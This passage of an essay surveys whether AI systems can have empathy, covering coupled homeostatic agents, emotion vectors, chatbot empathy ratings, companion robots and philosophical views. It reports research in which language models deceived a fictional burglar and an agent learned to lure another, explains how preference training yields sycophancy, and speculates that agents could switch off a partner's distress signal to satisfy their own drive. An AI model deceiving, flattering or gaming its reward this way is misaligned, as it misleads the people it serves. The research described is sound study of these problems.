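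Unlike Empathic DQN, EMOTE can improve its estimate of what another agent wants by watching more of that agent's behaviour. But it can only translate the other agent's goals into goals of its own. Senadeera and colleagues expect it to fail if the other agent has much more complicated goals, or if one agent collects things while the other explores. A robot that cared only about its battery might understand that Sam's knee hurt but have nothing to compare with his embarrassment in front of the older boys. The designers put the robot's concern for Sam into its reward, so more learning wouldn't remove it. They could remove it by setting λ to 1, and the robot would understand Sam just as well.

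### Tying one robot's needs to another's

A homeostatic robot earns reward by reducing its drive, the distance between its internal state and its set points. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) asked what would make such a learner share food. They based their simplest simulation on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. One agent had food, and the second depended on the first agent for food. At each step, the first could eat or pass food to the second. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step unless that agent ate. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

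Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One sensed only its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy. A third couldn't see its partner's energy, but its own drive included its partner's:

D = D_own + wD_partner

They set the weight w at 0.5. The fourth version had both the coupling and the ability to see.

In this simulation, low energy gives a drive of about 3.00 and high energy gives about 0.05. When the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing the food carries a 10% risk that the agent's own drive will rise by about 2.94 on the next step, an average rise of 0.29. Without coupling, the agent gains nothing in return, but with coupling, feeding the partner reduces the agent's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, which is far more than the average rise it risks. If both had low energy, the agent would gain more by eating first.

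The agents' behavior matched this arithmetic. Across 20 runs of each version, agents without coupling rarely shared, even when they could see that their partner was low on energy. Coupled agents shared, and both partners stayed alive much longer. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy fed the partner far more often than necessary, while those that could see it tended to wait until the partner needed food. So only coupling gave the agents a reason to help, and cognitive empathy made their help more efficient.

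The same pattern appeared when the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares, and when two agents moved freely around a field. Accidents in the field occasionally left one unable to move until the other brought food. Yoshida and Man describe a coupled agent that collected a food pellet, returned to its stranded partner and fed it until it could move again.

In these simulations, the agent received its partner's exact state directly. A robot would have to infer Sam's state from his or her face and voice. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) therefore gave each agent an outward expression, five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expressions. This resembles a baby learning what distress sounds like from her own crying.

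On the row of squares, agents that could only observe their partner kept the pair alive for about 350 steps on average. An unfed partner would last about as long, since it would start at its ideal energy, lose 0.003 a step and reach the limit of −1 after 333 steps. Coupled agents that had learned to read expressions kept the pair alive for 2,147 steps on average, or for 2,625 to 2,812 if they also used their partner's expression when choosing what to do.

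But coupled agents also managed between 1,125 and 1,628 steps when the part that read expressions was random and had learned nothing. Yoshida and Man didn't find this effect in the simpler simulation, and suggest that it occurred here because energy varied continuously. They have not explained it, so it is unclear how much of the helping depended on reading the partner correctly. The agents also expressed their energy in identical ways. Sam's face doesn't work like the robot's, so a robot would need some other way to connect the two, such as a caregiver who mirrors it.

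Further learning should strengthen the habit of helping rather than remove it, because a coupled agent receives a reward when its partner recovers. Coupling is therefore the kind of built-in social reward that Byrnes thinks lasting concern requires. But the agent learns to reduce its own drive, and feeding its partner is only one way to do that. If a robot estimated Sam's distress from his crying, it might also lower its drive by turning off its microphone, much as Mia might cover her ears. And if it could change w, it could immediately remove all the discomfort that came from Sam by setting w to zero.

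The simulated agents could do neither. Researchers could test them by adding an action that blocks the partner's expression and makes its distress appear to be zero. An agent that used this action whenever it was easier than fetching food would have come to share its partner's distress without becoming concerned for the partner.

### Representing self and other alike

Byrnes accepts that some overlap between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others is permanent, since the idea of tofu is the same whoever eats it, but he denies that this overlap makes anyone care. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to increase the overlap directly in language models. They took the idea from brain research. In that research, unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their responses to their own distress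 and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap for pain.

The training used pairs of sentences. In one, the model plans to steal something and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Each sentence produces a pattern of activity inside the model. The training adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two patterns at one layer, without rewarding honest answers.

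Carauleanu and colleagues then told three language models that they were in a house with Bob, a burglar. Each model was told that it wanted to steal an expensive object and which room the object was in. Bob wanted it too and asked where it was. The researchers counted it as deception if the model pointed him to the room with a cheap object. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested each result on 250 versions of the story. They also tried a treasure hunt and an escape room, which the training hadn't covered.

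| Result | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceived Bob before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| deceived Bob when asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| deceived Bob after training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| treasure hunt, before and after | 100%, 99.7% | 100%, 0% | 99.6%, 0% |
| escape room, before and after | 98.8%, 59.2% | 98.8%, 6.6% | 100%, 0.5% |
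| general ability score, before and after | 7.26, 7.30 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.50 |

Deception fell sharply in the original story, and the two larger models also became honest in the new ones. Mistral hardly changed in the treasure hunt, so it had learned something narrower. Mistral's reported initial rate of deception also differs between versions of the work. The abstract for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%.

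The evidence that greater overlap caused the honesty is less consistent than the behavioural results. When Carauleanu and colleagues compared the models' internal activity more widely, the difference between self and other had shrunk in Mistral and CalmeRys. In Gemma, it hadn't changed in the type of layer they measured first, but it had fallen from 11 to 7.67 in the attention layers, which they checked afterwards.

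Even if overlap did cause the honesty, a model can be honest without being concerned for anyone. A model that tells a burglar where the valuables are may be treating his request like its own without wanting him or the owner of the house to be better off. No one in the stories was in distress, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would do anything about someone's distress.

Too much overlap would also destroy the self-other distinction, which full affective empathy requires. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this with a story in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places. After training, Mistral and Gemma still always answered correctly when asked where Bob would think the object was, and CalmeRys did so 95.2% of the time. This shows that the models could still track Bob's beliefs, but the test did not cover whether they could tell his feelings from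 their own.

The hug example suggests why overlap might not last. If training makes "self" and "other" completely indistinguishable to the reward model, the model has to give every hug the same value. That value will settle at 0.5 if half the hugs the model encounters are the robot's own. The robot then values other people's hugs but badly underestimates its own. Any further training that rewards accurate predictions will separate the two features again. Such training would act less strongly on partial overlap, but it could still correct whatever part made the robot mistake another's reward for its own.

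Carauleanu and colleagues tested overlap against an opposing reward in a simulation with two agents. One agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal and earned points for luring the other to the wrong one. The researchers trained this agent for another 10,000 rounds with the same reward, while pushing its internal activity to be similar whether or not the other agent was nearby. The agent came to behave much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. So overlap can withstand a reward for deception while training continues to enforce the overlap.

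The paper doesn't report what happened after the enforcement stopped. To find out, researchers could give the trained agent several thousand more rounds with only the reward for deception, and check every few hundred rounds whether it had started luring the other agent away again.

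## Learning from written examples instead of shared situations

Mia learned what a distressed face meant while she was distressed herself. A language model can learn to write "that must have hurt" from people's accounts of being hurt, without being hurt itself. Lim and Yalçin contrast this with earlier agents, whose designers usually started from a theory of empathy and specified the steps from a person's expression to the agent's response. Learning responses from examples makes them more fluent but harder to control.

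### From predicting text to comforting people

Training usually has three stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model processes a very large body of human writing and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the correct token a probability of p, its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln p

Suppose a story contains the words "Sam fell off the swing and began to cry". If the model gave "cry" a probability of 0.6, its loss is 0.51, but if it gave "cry" only 0.05, its loss is 3.00 and training will change the model more. To keep its loss low across millions of stories, letters and arguments, the model has to learn a good deal about emotions. It predicts better if it has learned that falls hurt, that a boy may hide his tears from older boys, and that a friend will probably ask if he is all right. Sofroniew and colleagues trace the emotion concepts they found in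 Claude partly to this stage of training.

A pretrained model might still continue a sad message with a joke or another complaint, since people online do both. In the second stage, developers train it on examples of good conversations. Rashkin and colleagues published an early collection of these, EmpatheticDialogues, in 2019. In each conversation, one person opened with an emotional situation that called for empathy, and another replied. *When and How to Express Empathy in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Arzate Cruz, Montiel-Vazquez and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers trained and tested most systems for generating empathetic text on this collection. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but many of those tokens now come from sympathetic replies.

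In the third stage, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. A common version assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as A's score increases relative to the other. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. This kind of reward model predicts how much people will like a reply, not how good a situation will be for the learner.

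### Sympathy that turns into flattery

People sometimes prefer replies that don't help them. Suppose Mia, now grown up, tells a chatbot that she shouted at Sam and that he deserved it. Reply A says she had every right to be angry. Reply B says the argument sounds upsetting and asks how Sam took it. If 70% of people prefer A, the reward model will fit their choices best by scoring A about 0.85 higher than B, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Training will then make the chatbot more likely to take Mia's side whether or not she was right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

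In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed.

Someone who wanted Mia to be better off might risk annoying her. A model trained on preferences has no incentive to take that risk unless the people comparing replies reward it for honesty. It can earn its reward without helping anyone, like the robot that scored points whenever Sam stopped crying.

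Arzate Cruz and colleagues cite research by Cuadra and colleagues in which language models offered empathy indiscriminately, even towards viewpoints associated with harmful ideologies. Preference training may not be the only cause, since a model trained on conversations designed to call for sympathy has learned from few examples of withholding it.

### What the training leaves out

In the rule that described Mia's associations, learning is also driven by surprise, but Mia predicts her own distress, while a language model predicts a token. The model's loss depends only on how well it predicted the text, so a heartbreaking story that it predicts well gives a lower loss than a cheerful one that it predicts badly. While it processes Sam's fall, it has no state of its own to associate with the word "hurt". Many developers now add pictures and sound to the training, which gives the model more evidence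 of how people look and sound when they are hurt but does not cause it to feel hurt itself.

Even if the scores in the third stage are good or bad for the model, they depend on its reply and not on how the other person is doing. If a sad message regularly led to a well-liked reply, the model would receive high scores in the presence of distress. If those scores were anything like pleasure, the model would wrongly learn to pair pleasure with another's distress, like a robot that someone always recharges while a child is crying.

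Written descriptions can still teach a great deal. People who have never felt pain rated injuries described in words much as other people did, but they fared worse with silent clips of injuries. A system that learns from text would probably do best when someone describes their trouble in words. Nearly all comparisons between AI and human empathy have tested this situation.

### How people rate the replies

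*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), published in the British Medical Bulletin, reviewed fifteen comparisons from 2023 and 2024 in which a chatbot and health workers responded to real patients' questions or complaints. The chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings in thirteen, and dermatologists did better in the other two.

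Howcroft and colleagues were able to combine thirteen of the comparisons, four with GPT-3.5 and nine with GPT-4. On average, the chatbots' ratings were 0.87 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range of 0.54 to 1.20. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one is

Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 73%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Howcroft and colleagues put this at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. But the average hides very large differences between comparisons, as these six show.

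| Who wrote the human replies | What they were answering | Who rated the replies | Chatbot | AI's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient relations officers | patients' complaints | lay people and health workers | GPT-4 | 2.08 |
| doctors on a public forum | strangers' health questions | health workers | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 |
| mental health professionals | requests for support on social media | a psychology student and an intern | GPT-4 | 0.97 |
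| internal medicine staff | messages from their own patients | health workers | GPT-4 | 0.48 |
| neurologists | four common patient emails | people standing in for patients | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| dermatologists | questions from their own patients | lay people and health workers | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 |

Only the internal medicine staff and the dermatologists were answering their own patients, with access to those patients' records. The chatbot scored modestly higher than the internal medicine staff and well below the dermatologists. The doctors on the public forum were answering strangers for free, and raters judged fewer than 5% of their replies empathic, compared with 45% of the chatbot's. That gap is not surprising, since a chatbot does not get tired or rushed.

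None of the raters were the patients who had asked for help. Most were health workers, students or lay people, and they usually gave a single mark for empathy on an unvalidated scale. Only the comparison with the neurologists used an established questionnaire. It found the chatbot's smallest lead, though it covered just four emails.

All the raters judged written text. In one trial, patients spoke to the system and heard its answer, but the raters saw only a transcript. Length may also have helped the chatbots. In one comparison, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than those of plastic surgery staff, but its brief replies did not.

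Howcroft and colleagues conclude that written exchanges with AI are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy, though they acknowledge that the effect on patients' health is uncertain. Ratings by onlookers are not enough to support this conclusion. They are good evidence for the narrower claim that language models often write replies that observers recognise as empathic.

A smaller meta-analysis from 2026, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, combined four comparisons and found a similar advantage of 1.02 standard deviations for replies written with AI. The models in the British Medical Bulletin review are several generations old. Newer ones may well write better replies, but that would not solve the problem of who rates them.

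### The same reply with a different label

The raters in nearly all these comparisons did not know which replies came from a machine. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people think they know. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies written by AI. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

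In the first of these studies, as Zhao (2025) describes it, participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, waited sixty seconds for a reply supposedly written by another participant or an AI, and then rated how empathic it was. Those who believed a person had written the reply gave ratings 0.34 standard deviations higher than those who believed an AI had. Zhao repeated the procedure with a different language model and 272 participants in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, and found a difference of 0.47.

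If these ratings also follow a bell curve, a reply with the human label would get the higher rating about 60% of the time in the original study and 63% in the replication. The label's effect would then be smaller than the average lead in the medical comparisons, but simply subtracting one from the other wouldn't be valid because different people rated different things.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which participants received replies from a person or an AI, with labels that sometimes misstated the source. The AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two kinds of reply made people feel equally heard.

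Rubin and colleagues found that labelling a reply as human-written mattered most when it emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Zhao's results were similar, with clear differences for sharing and caring but only a small, uncertain one for understanding. This may be because people treat these claims differently. If Mia reads that she must have felt humiliated, she can check that against her own feelings, whoever wrote it. But "I feel sad with you" is a claim about the writer, which she has reason to doubt if the writer is a machine.

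General distrust of AI probably plays a part too. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical medical advice as less empathic and less reliable when it was labeled as coming from an AI. A label crediting both a doctor and an AI lowered the empathy ratings about as much as one crediting only an AI. PsyPost reports a similar pattern for therapy transcripts. Once people learned who had produced each transcript, they rated the human ones higher for both empathy and factual correctness, even though factual correctness doesn't depend on whether the writer cares.

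In Rubin and colleagues' studies, participants who merely suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply found it less empathic and supportive. Zhao did not find a reliable effect, though the replication was much smaller.

People also choose human empathy over AI empathy when offered both. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most earlier experiments assigned participants to a human or an AI, so high ratings for AI did not show that anyone would seek it out. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some of Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot's was available immediately. They might have wanted someone to feel for them, or just someone to spend time on them. An experiment could separate these motives by offering a reply that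 a person spent an hour writing without feeling anything.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

A reply can sound sad whatever produced it, so some researchers have looked inside the models. Anthropic explains how its team did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud".
2. They asked the model to write short stories in which characters experienced each emotion.
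3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity.
4. For each emotion, they identified a characteristic pattern of activity, which they called an emotion vector.
5. They ran the vectors across a large and varied collection of other documents, to check that they tracked something real.

A vector is a list of numbers, here describing how active different parts of the model are. The simplest way to find one for fear is to take the average activity during the frightened stories and subtract the average activity during the others. Researchers can then test whether the pattern has any effect by adding it to the model's activity while the model works:

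h′ = h + cv

Here h is the model's normal activity at some point, v is the emotion vector, and c sets how much of v the researchers add. They call this steering. If the model behaves differently when they add the fear vector, the fear pattern is one of the causes of its behaviour. Steering does not permanently change the model, unlike the self-other overlap training tried on other language models.

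Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude with emotion vectors changed its behaviour, decisions and task performance. According to *Gemotions*, a project that applied the same method to one of Google's openly available models, Claude's vectors were organised by pleasantness and arousal. Watanabe and colleagues' robot used a map with the same two axes, but its designers had to supply it. Claude seems to have acquired something similar from training on human writing, so a learner may not need feelings of its own to work out how emotions relate to each other.

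Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and leaves open whether they correspond to any feeling. Its summary compares the model to an actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect how he plays the part. An actor who learns that his character is terrified will speak and move differently, even if he is calm himself. Steering a model towards fear may do something similar. It shows that the model's representation of fear affects its behaviour, but not that the model feels fear.

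The vectors also come from stories about characters, so an active sadness vector could represent the sadness of the user, a fictional character, or the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversation. Only the Assistant's sadness could be a matching emotion. Researchers could test whose sadness the vector represents by suppressing it while a user describes a loss. If it represents the user's sadness, the model should get worse at saying what the user feels. If it represents the Assistant's, the model should still be able to say what the user feels but should respond differently. The second result would be some evidence for empathy in the functional sense, but it wouldn't show whether the model felt anything.

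### Robots that speak through language models

A language model can also supply a robot's words. Arzate Cruz and colleagues worry that people may tire of a robot that is always sympathetic, so they wanted Haru, a small tabletop robot from the Honda Research Institute Japan, to offer empathy only to people looking for it.

Their system uses the language model Llama 3.3 in two steps. First, the model classifies what someone has just said as seeking empathy, offering it or doing neither. If the person is seeking empathy, a second set of instructions tells the model to put strong emphasis on reacting emotionally, showing that it understands and asking about the person's feelings. Otherwise, Haru replies as usual. When a man described his girlfriend's surprise party for him, the model had Haru say that it felt "super happy" for him.

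Arzate Cruz and colleagues tested the first step on conversations recorded with Haru in the room. In one set, two of the researchers described emotional experiences to twelve volunteers, who played strangers, co-workers or close friends. In the other, thirteen children from four countries talked by video while Haru robots mediated. Llama identified 81% of the remarks that sought empathy, but only 51% of those that offered it. On a much larger collection of written exchanges, it did considerably worse than older, smaller language models trained for the task.

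For the second step, the researchers gave the system 308 recorded remarks, and it classified 166 as calling for empathy. Its replies to those remarks showed stronger signs of empathy than Haru's usual replies. This is a weak test, because the researchers had instructed the system to include those signs and used a language model to look for them. Nobody who talked to Haru rated its replies, and the analysis covered only the text.

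The results also suggest that the instructions require too much. By the model's own count, 60% of the empathic human remarks in these conversations contained no emotional reaction, 76% showed no explicit understanding of the other person's feelings and 66% included no question about them. People often seem to show empathy without some of these elements, perhaps because their faces and tone of voice convey part of it. Lim and Yalçin describe a virtual agent, M-Path, whose facial expressions alone conveyed affective empathy, and adding words did not significantly improve the effect.

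Arzate Cruz and colleagues hold that artificial agents can't truly feel or understand emotions, and they don't claim that Haru is happy about the party. They aim only for behaviour consistent with empathy. Haru's battery level and motor temperature don't affect its choice of words, so the same system would produce the same sentence on a phone.

ERICA, a lifelike android in Japan, responded to a person's troubles by mentioning someone else who had been through something similar. Fu, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *A Preliminary Study on Realizing Human–Robot Mental Comforting Dialogue via Sharing Experience*, wrote three short dialogues about job hunting, life during the pandemic and relationships. In one, a user says they feel down from being stuck at home. ERICA answers that a woman called Delina once told her how inconvenient it was to wear a mask every time she went out, then encourages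 the user to go for a walk.

Fu and colleagues recorded each dialogue twice, once with ERICA telling the other person's story in a low, sad voice and giving the encouragement in a cheerful one, and once with her voice neutral throughout. Sixteen people watched the videos and rated ERICA on a seven-point scale. The emotional voice raised her average rating for empathy from 3.81 to 4.88 and for encouragement from 4.25 to 5.19, but it didn't make viewers significantly more willing to talk to her when they were down.

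Both versions contained the same stories, so the experiment tested the effect of the voice, not of sharing experience. The viewers also watched someone else's scripted conversation, much like the onlookers in the medical comparisons.

ERICA's method and language models both draw on what other people have said about their lives, though language models do so on a much larger scale. This might even have an advantage, since a machine can't project its own experience of having a baby onto a new mother, as other new mothers tended to do. But it could still assume that the most common story in its training text applies to someone whose case is different.

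Fu and colleagues suggest adding a version in which ERICA talks only about the user, which would show whether Delina's story helps at all. Researchers could also add one in which ERICA claims the experience as her own. This first-person story should comfort people as much as Delina's does if they care mainly about the words, but less if they care whether the speaker has been through the experience.

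## Whether trained empathy without feeling is empathy

Suppose ERICA told Delina's story as its own, and hearing it made a lonely man feel better. Hardly anyone would say that ERICA had felt something for him. People disagree about whether empathy requires that feeling, and about what he would be missing without it.

### Empathy between doctor and patient

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that no machine could give patients the empathy they need. The paper defines clinical empathy as letting one's emotions guide one in imagining what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, such as when she hears she has cancer. It cites research linking this empathy to better care. Patients often hint anxiously at a symptom and tell the full story only if the doctor responds to the anxiety. They ignore about half of all medical recommendations,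 but are more likely to follow those of a doctor they trust, and they trust doctors who seem genuinely worried when there is reason to worry. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised with them at the diagnosis coped better afterwards.

According to Montemayor and colleagues, Sam's distress moves Mia, and her attention follows it. She doesn't infer his sadness, for instance by matching his face to a state she was once in, just as she doesn't infer her own from noticing that her head is hanging. The researchers say a machine can only apply general rules about patients to data about this one. In their view, because it has no intention to help, any help it gives is right only by accident.

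The claim that machines can only infer what others feel is the weakest part of this argument. A caregiver's frown changed the internal state of Watanabe and colleagues' robot without the robot first inferring what the caregiver felt. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, a partner's hunger was itself a reason for the coupled agent to act. Neither comes close to what a good doctor does, but they show that the claim applies to some possible designs but not all. "By accident" is also an odd description of a system that training has made reliably helpful. It fits better if the training rewarded pleasing people and the help was a by-product.

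Montemayor and colleagues say their argument requires the doctor to follow the patient's emotional shifts and be motivated to help, without requiring any particular conscious feeling. This lets them avoid the question of whether machines can be conscious, but it makes it harder to defend their claim that machine empathy is impossible, because engineers can try to build attention and motivation. They reply that even a conscious machine would lack the social and emotional motivation that empathy needs, but they don't show why nobody could ever supply it.

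Montemayor and colleagues also make an ethical argument. A patient with dementia might benefit from believing that a machine cared about her, but the benefit would depend on deceiving her. A patient who knows it is a machine might use it like a smart journal, to reflect on her feelings. They accept this use but object to calling it empathy, because hospitals under financial pressure could use the word to excuse giving patients less human attention. That is a good reason to be careful with the label, even if machines could empathise.

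How much feeling we should require of a machine may depend on its job. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that in health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a machine could plausibly do. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes an AI care assistant from uses such as psychotherapy, where many people think the patient must feel truly cared for.

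### Empathy as a costly signal

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), the psychologist Anat Perry tried to explain why people value sympathetic replies less once they learn that an AI wrote them. Tagesson and Stenseke, in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024), quote her two reasons, which are that nobody is sharing the recipient's pain or joy, and that the reply doesn't show the recipient is important, because the AI put no time or emotion into it. In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026), she calls human empathy a costly signal. People have limited energy for it and give more to those close to them, so someone who offers it unexpectedly may be someone to count on later.

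Some invented numbers show how the signal works. Mia thinks there is a 50% chance that a new colleague cares about her. If he does, there is a 90% chance that he will stay late to listen to her troubles, and if he doesn't, there is a 20% chance. He stays. The probability that he cares is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot cares about her, its patient listening should leave that estimate at 50%, because the chatbot is certain to listen whether or not it cares.

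*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* supports part of this, since recipients paid attention to how much effort went into a reply. But in two of its studies, as many as a quarter of participants chose AI replies most of the time.

Perry's second reason concerns what empathy is worth to the recipient, not whether it exists. A nurse who is moved by every patient on the ward singles nobody out, but she still empathises. Tagesson and Stenseke make a similar point about parents, whose empathy has value even if the child doesn't recognise it. They add that attitudes towards AI can change. In one experiment they cite, researchers led people to believe that an AI had caring motives, and those people found it more empathetic. This shows that people's beliefs affect their ratings, but the beliefs could be false, and a signal of care is useful only if it is accurate.

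Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI that puts one person above everyone else. This would make its attention selective, but an AI assigned to Mia would be just as devoted to anyone else who had bought it. A robot with needs of its own would come closer to what Perry has in mind. If comforting Sam used charge the robot needed, and it could have left him alone, it would be giving something up to help him. So the argument that machines give up nothing when they help is stronger against today's chatbots than against machines in general.

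### Pretending to feel

Sherry Turkle, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology sociologist who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy" in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*. She writes that a chatbot can't feel pain, risks nothing in a conversation and doesn't care what happens to the person afterwards. In Harvard Gazette's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), she says the deception starts as soon as a chatbot uses the word "I", because nobody is there.

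*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* makes a narrower version of the complaint. Today's AI may recognise emotions well, but it is untruthful when it writes as if it shares them. Developers could address this by having the chatbot write "that sounds humiliating" instead of "I feel sad with you".

Turkle would probably not be satisfied, because she thinks people respond to a machine that seems to care even when they know it doesn't. The New Republic's *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* describes how her research associate gave ChatGPT Turkle's memoir and told it to play her mother, Harriet, who died in 1968. Turkle found its answers sentimental and full of clichés. She knew she was not talking to her mother, but she kept asking it intensely personal questions.

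In *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle (2023) says chatbots can only simulate empathy, partly because they "have not known the arc of human life". That requirement is too strict, since a 25-year-old therapist hasn't known most of that arc either, and people who have never felt pain can sympathise with those who do. Her objection is more convincing if the point is that chatbots have no life at all.

In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues ask whether a machine's empathy helps people, setting aside whether it is real. They cite evidence that people feel as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person, and that they often tell virtual agents more because they worry less about being judged. In their informal trials, ChatGPT didn't tire of expressing empathy or favour one group over another, whereas people do both. They agree with Turkle that it would be dishonest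 to hide from users that they are talking to a machine.

The benefits may be brief. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that talking to a caring chatbot made people less lonely, especially the loneliest, but they were no less lonely the next day. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, replied that a comfort people have to come back for every day sounds addictive.

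Even a lasting benefit wouldn't show that the chatbot had empathised. A sugar pill can relieve a headache without containing a painkiller. Inzlicht and colleagues don't claim that a benefit shows empathy, and they share Turkle's worry that people who get used to endless sympathy may become dissatisfied with their friends. Much of the disagreement is therefore about long-term effects on people, which researchers can study without knowing what a machine feels.

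### A state that does the work of empathy

A functionalist can defend machine empathy without relying on its benefits. Functionalists hold that anything that functions as empathy is empathy, so a robot empathises if Sam's distress puts it into a state that functions like the robot's own distress and competes with its other needs.

Lim and Yalçin compare the dispute to one about language. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write sensible replies without understanding a word. If the notes were about a bereavement, he could send back appropriate condolences without knowing that anyone had died.

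Functionalists often reply that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing. For empathy, they have a simpler reply: the room doesn't do what empathy does. News of a death changes which note comes out, but it doesn't make anything in the room go worse or displace any other plan. Functionalism is therefore more demanding than it may seem, because by this standard a chatbot whose sympathetic words depend on nothing like its own distress doesn't empathise either.

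The room is a weaker objection to a robot that does meet the standard. A critic could still say that such a robot feels nothing, for example because it isn't alive. A functionalist would answer that nothing is missing if every cause and effect of distress is present. Adding more functions to the robot can't settle this disagreement, because the critic doesn't think feeling is a function.

### Perceiving someone else's sadness

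Phenomenologists, philosophers who study experience from the point of view of the person having it, think the debate starts from the wrong account of empathy. Quick's *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* sets out a view that comes from Edith Stein and Max Scheler and that Dan Zahavi has developed more recently. On this view, when Mia sees Sam crying, she sees his sadness as his, without having to infer or imagine it, and she need not feel sad herself. Emotional contagion doesn't count as empathy, because a baby who has caught another's distress is simply distressed.

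For a phenomenologist, empathy doesn't require a matching emotion, so an anaesthetist who calmly recognises a patient's fear would qualify. This would seem to help machines, but a robot would still have to experience something, because perceiving someone's sadness is itself an experience. A camera with software that outputs "sad" detects something about a person's face but has no experience of their sadness.

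A functionalist could adopt the idea without that requirement. The robot would have to represent Sam as someone for whom things can go well or badly, and keep his states separate from its own. Neither the simplest emotional contagion nor a face classifier does this.

People also see sadness where there may be none, which is a difficulty for the phenomenologists. Someone who hears ERICA's low voice may simply perceive her as sad. Quick argues that anyone who empathises with a robot is already treating it as something that has experiences, and so as deserving at least minimal moral consideration. Quick may be right about that person's attitude, but the attitude doesn't show that ERICA has experiences, so people can't tell by direct perception which machines do.

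### Castles and copied robots

Lim and Yalçin argue that empathy may seem more authentic when it comes about in the right way, just as a theme-park castle may seem more authentic when artisans have built it with the old techniques.

The argument could be about how people perceive the robot or about what the robot is. Lim and Yalçin mostly write about perception, and there the argument is plausible, since people do care where things come from. As an argument about what the robot is, it depends on whether empathy is more like a banknote or a skill. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because the right bank didn't issue it, but a swimmer can swim whether she learned from her father or from a book. The castle example could support either comparison. The artisans' version still isn't an eighteenth-century castle, but a concrete one that could withstand a siege would do what castles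 were for.

We can use the copied robot to test which comparison fits. Suppose robot A spends a year at playgrounds, where it gets knocked over, runs low on charge, and learns to connect children's distress with its own. It is there when Sam falls off the swing. An engineer then copies everything A has learned, including its memories, into robot B, which has an identical body but has never left the factory. Lim and Yalçin mention a real technique of this kind, in which developers save a copy of what a system has learned, called a checkpoint, and continue training from it.

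When B meets Sam, it does exactly what A would have done, for the same internal reasons, so if A can empathise, B seems able to as well. B's word "hurt" is connected to its own damage sensors, and the next knock will put B in the state A was in. If an engineer copied A's memories into a phone instead, the word would lose that connection, because a phone has no legs to damage. The capacity therefore seems to depend on a machine's current body and connections.

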